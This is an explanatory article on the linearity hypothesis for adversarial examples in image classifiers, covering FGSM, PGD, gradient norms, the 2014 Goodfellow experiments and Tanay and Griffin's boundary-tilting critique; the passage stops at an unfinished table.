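# The linearity hypothesis for adversarial examples and its critiques

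## Adversarial examples and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a typical example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a whale, but labels it a turtle after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One of the oldest explanations is the linearity hypothesis, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy put forward in 2014. They argued that networks behave almost like linear functions, and that a linear function of very many inputs can add up many tiny changes into one large change in output.

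### Scores, boundaries and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (for an image, the pixel values), computes a score for each class, and assigns the label with the highest score. With two classes, the sign of a single score f(x) gives the label, and the points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, or |f(x)| with two classes. An attack succeeds when it moves the score toward the wrong class by more than the margin. The distance from x to the boundary differs from the margin because it also depends on how steeply the score changes along the way.

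A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Its boundary is flat, so the shortest route from x to the boundary runs along w and has length |f(x)| divided by the length of w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends this calculation to real networks. The attack replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The average change was about 0.2% of the length of the image vector for GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and 20% for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

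Many of the networks in this debate are ReLU networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) treats the whole network as piecewise linear because each such step is piecewise linear, and chaining piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes exactly w·x + b for some fixed w and b. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the inputs that share one such formula form a polyhedron. The formula changes from one polyhedron to the next.

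This construction alone does not establish the linearity hypothesis. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that networks with random initial weights have far fewer, with the average number along a line growing only in proportion to the number of units. But the average distance to the nearest crease also shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, so even a short step may cross creases in a big network. Whether the network is close to linear over that step depends on how much w changes from piece to piece.

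The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the score (or of the loss, the penalty that training minimises) with respect to each input coordinate. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w everywhere. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of its score at x is the w of the piece that contains x.

### The 2013 finding and the pocket explanation

Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They wanted to find the image closest to x, in Euclidean distance, that the network would assign to a class they chose. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes the method Szegedy's group used. The exact problem is hard, so the group minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss for the chosen class, and searched for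 the weight that gave the smallest successful change.

On ImageNet, the altered images looked identical to the originals. Slides from a November 2014 Carnegie Mellon reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, report that on MNIST an average distortion of 0.063 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero, while much stronger random noise left it at 51%. Networks with other architectures, or trained on other subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered images. Softmax regression, a shallow model with linear scores, was also vulnerable.

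A network can do well on a test set and yet make an error close to almost every test image. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets of extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin make the analogy concrete with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly, except that it mislabels every rational number. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is rational with probability zero, so the measured error is zero, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point.

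The example shows that the two observations can coexist, but Tanay and Griffin object that it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed only to the high non-linearity of deep networks, a view the 2014 paper aimed to refute. The analogy also cannot hold literally, because a network's scores vary continuously. If one point gets a wrong label by a clear margin, a small ball around it gets the same wrong label. The remaining question is how large these pockets are.

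Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points by adding random noise to them and checking whether the wrong label survived. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers (two for MNIST, one for ImageNet) and drew noise 100 times at each strength. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion to move the images completely out of the wrong class. The original images kept their labels under even stronger noise. Adversarial images are therefore not isolated points, but their labels are less stable under noise than those of ordinary images.

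The pocket picture may survive in a weaker form. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to each of more than 100 images, move each image to its own arbitrarily chosen class. With C classes and n images, one perturbation has to match n prescribed labels, and a rough count suggests that this requires about Cⁿ differently labelled regions around an image, which is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰. This toy estimate gives little information about the shape of the regions, but it suggests that an enormous number of regions with wrong classes surround an image.

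### Norms and budgets

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. If δ is the vector of changes to each coordinate, its ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used ℓ∞ because an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the pixel range, so a sensible classifier should ignore a change that stays below that limit at every pixel.

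The choice of norm matters when comparing images of different sizes. If each of d pixels changes by an amount a, the change has ℓ∞ size a regardless of d, but its ℓ2 length is √(d·a²) = a√d. A change of 0.01 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of 0.28 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit. On the ImageNet network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, which takes 146,523 input values, the same change has a length of about 3.8. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, therefore let the ℓ2 budget grow as √d when they compare image sizes. Keeping the budget fixed allows less change per pixel as images grow, and may lead to the opposite conclusion about whether size matters.

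Neither norm models human vision well. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a change that is large in both norms, but few people would notice it.

### The first-order rule

Let g be the input gradient of a differentiable function f at x. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ.

An attacker who wants the largest increase picks the δ within the budget that maximizes g·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can move independently. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, reached when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the total increase is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. Under an ℓ2 budget, the length of δ is at most ε. Since g·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, the best δ has length ε and points in the direction of g. The increase is then ε times the ℓ2 norm of g.

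Both results follow the rule that the largest first-order change is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this rule for every ℓp budget, where the dual norm is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The rule is exact for linear functions, a case that MIT's *lecture 11* works through. It is an approximation for all other functions, and the terms it omits can dominate once the step has a finite size.

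Take a gradient of g = (3, −4, 12). Its ℓ1 norm is 19 and its ℓ2 norm is 13.

| Budget | Best perturbation | First-order increase |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.9 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | (0.023, −0.031, 0.092) | 1.3 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.173 | (0.040, −0.053, 0.160) | 2.25 |

At ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 attack changes the score less than the ℓ∞ attack, because the ℓ∞ perturbation in the first row has a Euclidean length of 0.173. When allowed that length, as in the last row, the ℓ2 attack changes the score more, because it puts most of the perturbation into the third coordinate, where the slope is steepest. The same rule gives the smallest ε that flips the label. If the score at x is −1.5 and the function is linear, that ε is 1.5/19, about 0.08, under ℓ∞ and 1.5/13, about 0.12, under ℓ2.

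Now suppose each coordinate moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The eight equally likely patterns change f by ±1.9, ±1.3, ±1.1 or ±0.5. The average change is zero and the typical size (the root mean square) is 1.3. With three coordinates, their effects on f barely cancel, and one random pattern in eight is the best attack. With many coordinates, they cancel far more. If all d entries of the gradient have size a, the aligned change moves f by εad, while the random one typically moves it by εa√d. The ratio is √d, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 383 for the ImageNet network above.

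*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a version of this for distances. Noise in a random direction has to be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label. The result extends to curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. The paper also considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m), so it falls to 10 when the attacker controls a hundredth of the dimensions. On four trained image networks, with subspaces down to that size, the average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction.

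A linear function can therefore be stable under heavy noise yet fail under a faint aligned change, the combination that made the 2013 result look so odd, even though it has no pockets. The same arithmetic somewhat weakens Tabacof and Valle's test. Random noise moves an image very little in any one direction, so the image could stay inside a region under strong noise even if the region is thin in a few directions.

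### Large gradients, constant gradients and linear functions

The first-order rule uses only the gradient at x, but the gradient may change direction between x and x + δ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that takes many small steps along the sign of the loss gradient and recomputes the gradient before each one. After each step, PGD moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On a linear score, PGD ends at the same point as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of the 2014 paper, which takes a single step of size ε. On a function whose gradient changes direction, PGD can find much more damaging perturbations than FGSM.

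Three properties need to be distinguished here. The first is having a large gradient, where "large" is meaningful only relative to the margin. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the gradient of every score and the margin ten times larger, but leaves every adversarial example unchanged.

If the gradient hardly changes anywhere within the perturbation budget, the function is locally linear and the first-order rule is accurate there. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. A linear function has the same gradient across the whole input space, which is a much stronger condition than being locally linear around each image.

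Neither linearity nor a large gradient guarantees that a function's output will change much over a given step, as two one-dimensional examples show. The function 0.001x is linear, and a step of 0.1 changes it by 0.0001. The second example is a zigzag that alternates between slopes of 100 and −100 over intervals of length 0.0005. Its gradient has size 100 everywhere except at the corners, so the first-order rule predicts a change of 10 for a step of 0.1, but the output never changes by more than 0.05. A ReLU network can compute either function over a bounded range.

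The linearity hypothesis explains an attack only if the network's gradient is large enough relative to the margin and constant enough over the perturbation budget. The network need not be linear as a whole. These conditions need separate evidence, because a network with large gradients may not be close to linear within the budget, and a nearly constant gradient may be too small for an attack to succeed.

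## The linearity hypothesis as stated in 2014

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described the mapping from input to output in deep networks as "fairly discontinuous". In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Their weaker claim is that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional input space is enough to produce adversarial examples, without any exotic property of deep networks. Their stronger claim is that linearity is the primary cause of the vulnerability found in real networks. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook that Goodfellow co-wrote, softens this to "one of the primary causes".

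In 2016, Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as generally accepted, though they rejected it themselves. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists it as the "linearity hypothesis" and reports that no explanation is universally accepted.

### The dot-product argument

In a single linear unit with activation w·x, a perturbation η adds w·η to the activation. The first-order rule is exact here, so under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, η = ε·sign(w) raises the activation the most. (The 2014 paper gives η = sign(w), but its result needs the factor ε.) The increase is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which equals εmn for n inputs with an average weight magnitude of m.

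An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so n = 784. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the aligned perturbation moves the activation by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.1, moving each pixel by +0.25 or −0.25 at random produces a shift with a standard deviation of only 0.025 × √784 = 0.7, which is smaller by a factor of √n = 28.

If a logistic function turns the activation into a probability, the model assigns an image with an activation of −10 a 0.005% probability of belonging to the positive class. Typical random noise leaves that probability below 0.01%, but the aligned perturbation raises the activation to 9.6 and the probability to 99.99%.

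Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. A linear unit responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights. A faint pattern that matches the signs of the weights can therefore decide the label, even alongside a bolder pattern whose positive and negative contributions to the activation cancel. The same faint pattern works on every image because the weights w do not depend on the input x.

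Dimension matters because ε limits the change to each pixel but not the sum of the changes. With m still at 0.1 and a budget of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the shift on an MNIST digit is only 0.31. On an input of 146,523 values, the input size of Tabacof and Valle's ImageNet network, it is 57. This would explain why attacks on large photographs can be invisible while attacks on small digits usually are not. However, the comparison holds m fixed, and trained weights may well be smaller when there are more of them. The margin the shift must overcome could also grow with n.

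Even so, the linearity argument explains why models without hidden layers, such as softmax regression or a logistic regression that only separates 3s from 7s, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The high non-linearity of deep networks could not explain this.

### From linear models to deep networks

The argument for extending the hypothesis to deep networks depends on how people design them. Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss, which backpropagation computes by multiplying derivatives backward through the layers. A sigmoid unit maps its weighted sum z to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.007 at z = 5, where the unit is nearly saturated. A few saturated layers in a row shrink the derivative of the loss to almost zero. Practitioners therefore tune sigmoid networks to keep most units near z = 0, where the curve is almost straight. Between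 z = −1 and z = 1, it stays within 0.02 of the line 0.5 + 0.25z.

Other units are designed to avoid the problem. A ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever it is active. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so its gradient is the weight vector of that sum. An LSTM, a unit for sequences such as text, carries its memory from one step to the next largely by addition. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers made all these units behave very linearly because linear behaviour is easy to optimise. They conjectured that the resulting networks are too linear to resist a perturbation worked out for a linear model.

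The history of maxout lends this some support. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced a unit designed to work with dropout, a training method that switches off a random subset of inputs and hidden units at each update. Dropout in effect trains a huge family of smaller networks that share their weights. To average their predictions, practitioners run the full network with its weights halved. This shortcut is exact for softmax regression and for stacks of linear layers. In deeper networks it is exact only if each layer is linear over the range of inputs that the different dropout patterns produce. Goodfellow and colleagues thus had a reason to want linearity over a fairly wide range a year before anyone blamed it for adversarial examples. They also argued that dropout encourages large linear regions around the training data, because each maxout unit has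 to give roughly the same output whichever of its inputs are missing.

A network built from primarily linear parts is not necessarily close to linear itself. Whether a trained network is close enough to linear over a step of size ε has to be tested by experiment. The textbook chapter treats the parts and the whole network separately, describing the building blocks as primarily linear and adding that the overall function also proves to be highly linear in some experiments.

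The hypothesis allows that deep networks can be made robust. A shallow linear model cannot be constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. The universal approximation theorem says that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate such a function to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the approximation, and ordinary training does not reward robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it somewhat misguided to criticize deep networks in particular, because linear models have the same weakness and cannot overcome it.

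### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear around x, an attacker can treat it as a linear model whose weights are the input gradient. Let J(x, y) be the loss on an image x with the correct label y, and let ∇J be its gradient with respect to x. The first-order rule then gives the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget:

η = ε·sign(∇J).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to the input. Logistic regression shows how this relates to the dot-product argument. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to x is −y·w times a positive number. The sign of the gradient is therefore −y·sign(w), so FGSM adds ε·sign(w) to an image of the negative class and subtracts it from an image of the positive class. No other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε increases this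 model's loss more. FGSM has no such guarantee in a deep network.

FGSM needs only one gradient, computed in a single backward pass through the network, whereas the 2013 method solved an optimisation problem for every image. This made FGSM fast enough for training on adversarial examples to be practical. It also tested the linearity hypothesis. If deep networks were as erratic near their inputs as the pocket explanation suggested, one large step along a gradient measured at the original input should often have failed to produce an adversarial example.

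### The attack results

The models seldom classified FGSM examples correctly. The table gives the share that each model misclassified and the average probability it assigned to its wrong answers. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
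| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

For comparison, the maxout network got 0.94% of the unaltered MNIST digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating x by a small angle toward the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples.

MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and about 64 times the 8-bit step that motivated the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that each pixel essentially records either ink or no ink. People can also still read the altered digits easily. These are fair reasons to expect the label to stay the same, but the perturbations are visible.

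On CIFAR-10, ε is measured in different units. Preprocessing left the data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The maxout experiments on CIFAR-10 used contrast normalisation and whitening, which removes correlations between pixels. After whitening, a change of 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed change in pixel brightness, so it is hard to judge from ε alone how visible the attack would be.

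The most famous example comes from ImageNet and fits the dot-product argument best, because ε is tiny and n is very large. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. The perturbation by itself looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow points out in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change exists only in the 32-bit numbers that the network receives, and that converting the image back to 8 bits for publication removes it. This is a single image, though, and the 2014 paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

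The maxout network withstood about one attack in ten, while the softmax classifier withstood one in a thousand. Either a mostly linear network or a perfectly linear one with larger margins might produce this result, so the error rates cannot distinguish between them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on noise. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, so a linear model should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. They generated 10,000 noise images with independent standard normal pixels and counted an error whenever a model trained on MNIST gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them with an average confidence of 92.8%, and softmax regression erred on 59.8% with an average confidence of 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, one step along the gradient of a chosen class's probability was enough to get noise classified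 as that class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. These results fit the linearity hypothesis well, but they concern inputs very far from the data. A network could be close to linear there and still be strongly nonlinear within a small distance of a real image.

### Scores along the attack direction

To test linearity more directly, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image of a 4 along its FGSM direction, from ε = −15 to 15. They plotted the ten logits of a maxout network trained in the ordinary way. Logits are the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. The plotted logits look like a few straight segments. The network labels the image correctly only in a narrow band around ε = 0, and outside that band the wrong labels persist over long stretches.

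The plot counts against fine pockets, at least along this line, because the errors fill continuous intervals. It is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. Its logits must therefore be piecewise linear in ε, and only the small number of visible bends is informative. A finite network also has finitely many linear pieces along any line, so its logits are exactly linear beyond the last bend, however they behave near the image.

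The plot's scale is a bigger problem. The MNIST attacks used ε = 0.25, and the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 is one sixtieth of the horizontal axis. The logits could bend several times in that interval without the plot showing it. Goodfellow later published a similar trace for an image of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to +10, and described the logits there as linear "far from the data".

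Other work examines perturbations within the budget. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces maps of the labels that a CIFAR-10 network gives around many randomly chosen images. One axis of each map follows the gradient and the other follows a random orthogonal direction, both from −ε to ε. The boundaries look roughly straight at this scale, which is the right one for testing the hypothesis, but the maps show only the winning class, so the underlying scores could still curve. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more linear pieces on the way to an FGSM example than in a random direction and treats this as a refutation of the hypothesis. However, the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them.

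### Ensembles and generative models

In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to rule out two other explanations. One was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging many networks should remove. To test this, they trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, varying the random seeds for the initial weights, the dropout patterns and the order of the training data. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples when they attacked it as a whole with ε = 0.25, no better than a single network, and still misclassified 87.9% when they computed the perturbation from only one member.

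The second figure is more informative, because if each network's weaknesses were its own, the eleven unaffected networks should have outvoted the twelfth. The linearity hypothesis predicts the ensemble's failure, since the average of twelve linear functions with similar weights is another linear function with similar weights. But the networks also shared an architecture and a training set, and any flaw that came from either would also survive averaging.

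The other explanation is that classifiers fail because they learn only to tell the classes apart and never learn what real inputs look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, might then be less confident on altered ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that misclassifies 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits. They chose it because its inference procedure is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through it, and because it classifies digits without a separate classifier on top, so any errors come from the generative model itself. At ε = 0.25, the MP-DBM misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples.

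So generative training is not enough by itself, though Goodfellow and colleagues allow that some other form of it could help. Neither control measures linearity. They make the hypothesis more credible by weakening two competing explanations, but they don't test explanations based on the training data or the features that networks learn from it.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

The linearity hypothesis bundles together five claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

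1. Linear behaviour suffices to produce adversarial examples.
2. The large number of input dimensions drives the effect.
3. Deep networks are linear enough within the perturbation budget for the linear argument to apply to them.
4. Adversarial examples transfer between models because the models share the same approximately linear behaviour.
5. Less linear models resist attack.

Networks could be nearly linear around their inputs and be vulnerable because of large gradients that have little to do with input dimension. Different models, however nonlinear, could also be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples because they learn the same features.

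The success of FGSM bears most directly on whether deep networks are linear enough. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, note that the attack works only if local information at x predicts how the model behaves near x. An error rate near 90% means that the gradient at x usually stays a useful guide for the whole step, but not that the first-order approximation is accurate. Suppose that a score has to rise by 1.5 to flip the label and the approximation predicts a rise of 10. The attack succeeds even if the true rise is only 2. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues also discourage using FGSM because PGD performs much better. The two attacks coincide on a linear score, so PGD's advantage suggests that gradients change within the budget.

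FGSM also gives some support to the claim that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples. The softmax classifier's 99.9% error under FGSM confirms on real data that linear models can be vulnerable, as the arithmetic implies. Neither the experiment nor the arithmetic shows that every linear classifier with many inputs must be vulnerable.

Linearity can be sufficient to produce adversarial examples without being their primary cause. Goodfellow reports finding adversarial examples for every model he and his colleagues had tested, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the label of the closest training example and compute no weighted sum. Something other than a linear score must therefore also be able to produce them.

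The attack results do not show how input dimension affects vulnerability. MNIST images have 784 input values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but the two experiments also differ in data, architecture, preprocessing and perturbation size. Isolating the effect of dimension would require changing the image size while holding the rest fixed.

They also provide almost no evidence about transfer, because the gradient nearly always came from the network under attack. The closest to an exception is the attack on an ensemble that used the gradient of only one member. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer separately by measuring how often different models agree on the wrong label.

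FGSM is an especially poor test of whether less linear models resist attack. It relies on the gradient at x, so it can fail on a strongly curved model even when adversarial examples lie well within the perturbation budget. This is gradient masking, and someone who used only FGSM would mistake it for robustness. The 2014 paper bases its claim that less linear models resist attack mainly on radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near stored points. The lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) list "various non-linear units" among the defences that had failed, which suggests that curvature alone does not protect a network.

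If the hypothesis is right, designers face a trade-off, because the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several kinds of models with quadratic units, and every one that was curved enough to resist perturbation had a high error even on its training data. They hoped that more powerful optimisation methods would eventually make such models trainable.

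## Boundary tilting as a rival explanation

Tanay and Griffin proposed a geometric alternative to the linearity hypothesis in 2016. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. Training pushes the decision boundary to separate the classes inside that region, but does little to constrain where the boundary runs outside it. The boundary can therefore run almost alongside the images. Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples exist when it does, because a small step out of the region then crosses the boundary.

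Linear models can be vulnerable without the dense pockets proposed in 2013, because a flat boundary can lie close to the data. If the boundary is far from the data, linearity does no harm. Tanay and Griffin also object to the dot-product argument because, although the shift w·η grows with the number of pixels, so does the activation w·x that it has to overcome. They found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make the perturbations fainter.

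### Mirror images and adversarial strength

A large enough budget fools any classifier, so counting successful attacks requires a decision about which perturbations are small. Tanay and Griffin wanted a definition for linear classifiers that avoids this decision. Let the boundary have a weight vector c of length 1 and a constant c₀, so that d(x) = c·x + c₀ is the signed distance from x to the boundary. Moving x by −d(x)c takes it to the nearest point on the boundary. Moving it the same distance again gives its mirror image,

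m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

This is the nearest input that the classifier assigns to the other class with the same confidence.

If the weight vector captures the real difference between 3s and 7s, the mirror image of a 3 should be a 7. Tanay and Griffin make this strict by saying that a linear classifier has no adversarial examples if and only if mirroring each class produces exactly the other class. They count any mirror image that does not belong to the opposite class as an adversarial example.

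Hardly any real classes could satisfy this condition. It also departs from the usual definition of an adversarial example, because a mirror image can count as adversarial even if the change is large and obvious. Conversely, two classes that differ only by a faint tint could satisfy the condition even though a tiny change flips the label, because that change also alters the image's true class.

To separate faint perturbations from obvious ones, Tanay and Griffin define adversarial strength. If i and j are the mean images of the two classes, the strength for the first class is

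s = arctan(‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖).

The denominator is the distance that mirroring moves the mean i, and the numerator is the distance from i's mirror image to j. The strength is zero if the mirror image lands on j, and it tends to a right angle as the boundary approaches i.

The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer, has zero strength because its boundary bisects the line from i to j at a right angle. The deviation angle δ is the angle between the nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector and c. Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, which are a distance D apart. Each mean is then (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary, so mirroring moves i by D·cos δ. The points i, m(i) and j form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is D, so m(i) is D·sin δ from j. The ratio of this distance to the distance i moved is tan δ,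 and the strength is δ.

As the deviation angle δ grows, the distance D·cos δ shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. At 60 degrees the mirrored mean is half as far from the original as it would be with the nearest-centroid classifier, and at 87 degrees about a twentieth as far. If the boundary does not pass midway between the means, the class nearer to it has the stronger adversarial examples.

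### How a boundary tilts at little cost

A boundary could come this close to the data and still classify them well if it rotates towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Let z be such a direction, and let u be the direction at right angles to z that the classifier mainly uses. If the weight vector makes an angle θ with u, an image with coordinates a along u and b along z gets the score

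a·cos θ + b·sin θ,

with the origin placed so that the constant is zero.

If the data do not vary along z, b is zero for every image. Changing θ then multiplies every score by the same positive factor, as long as θ stays below a right angle, so the classifier labels these images exactly as before. The distance to the boundary shrinks by that factor too, so an attacker who can move along z needs a much smaller change.

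When the data vary slightly along z, some labels change. Tanay and Griffin work out how many for a normally distributed cloud of data centred on the boundary. Stretching the z axis until the cloud is round turns the angle θ into arctan(r·tan θ), where r is the standard deviation along z divided by that along u. In a round cloud, two boundaries through the centre that differ by an angle φ disagree on a fraction φ/π of the data. Tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ therefore changes this fraction of the classifications:

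[arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)] / π.

In the paper's example, the variances are 1 along u and 10⁻⁶ along z, so r is 0.001. The boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees. In the stretched picture these angles become 0.009 and 0.36 degrees, and only 0.2% of the classifications change. If u is also the direction between the class means, the same tilt brings the means about six times closer to the boundary. Tilting to 89 degrees would bring them 57 times closer and change 1.8% of the classifications.

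The variance along z limits how far the boundary can tilt. Tanay and Griffin show that an accurate boundary normally has to stay more than one standard deviation from the class mean, measured along its weight vector. A very faint attack is therefore possible only if the data vary very little in some direction. High-resolution images may have many such directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

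### The half-image problem

To show that linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, Tanay and Griffin built a problem with two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise between 0 and 1. The right half is black (0) in one class and white (1) in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 5,000 images of each class. A linear SVM places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. The trained SVM separated the two classes perfectly on both the training images and new ones.

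The SVM's weights were near zero on the left half of the image and near 1 on the right half, so its weight vector pointed the same way as the nearest-centroid classifier's. Moving a black-and-noise image to the boundary turns its black right half grey, and moving it on to its reflection across the boundary turns that half white. Each class is the other's reflection, so this linear classifier has no adversarial examples despite its 10,000 input dimensions.

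The dot-product argument correctly predicts a large shift here. With a weight of 1 on each of 5,000 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 moves the score by 1,250. But every image's score starts 2,500 from the boundary, so the attacker has to change each pixel in the right half by 0.5, which people can also see. The example refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension always produce adversarial examples. It does not refute the more cautious claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues also made, that a linear model with enough inputs *can* have them. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that the problem is very artificial.

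They then produced strong adversarial examples by replacing 5% of the images in each class with pure noise while keeping the labels. Nothing in a noise image reveals its label, so no classifier can do better than 2.5% error on new data. A soft-margin SVM, which may misclassify some training images at a penalty, was little affected by the noise images. Its deviation angle was 0.032 of a right angle, and its training error was 2.2%. A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, did so with a deviation angle of 0.97 of a right angle.

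The perturbations for the soft-margin SVM still visibly changed the right half of the image, but those for the hard-margin SVM were barely perceptible, high-frequency patterns with no obvious meaning. If the boundary passes midway between the class means, the formula for D·cos δ gives an average image a Euclidean distance of about 34 from the soft-margin boundary and only 1.6 from the hard-margin one. Spread over 10,000 pixels, a change of 1.6 is typically 0.016 per pixel, or four steps of an 8-bit image.

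A pattern of weights over the right half that sums to zero adds nothing to the score of a clean image, because the right half of a clean image is uniform. There are 4,999 independent patterns like this, and the noise images differ along all of them. If the training set still had 5,000 images per class, only 500 were noise, so some combination of the patterns can give every noise image the score its label requires without changing any clean score. The trained SVM may not have found exactly this solution, but the solution shows why an SVM can memorise the noise without changing its scores on clean images. An attacker can then add a faint copy of the same combination to a clean image and flip its label. High dimension contributes here by providing extra directions in which the SVM can overfit.

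### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin propose a classification that centers on whether a tilt improves accuracy. They compare each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier and with the most accurate linear classifier for the problem. If several tie for most accurate, they use the one with the smallest deviation angle.

| Type | Deviation angle of the classifier | Effect of the tilt on accuracy |
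|---|---|---|
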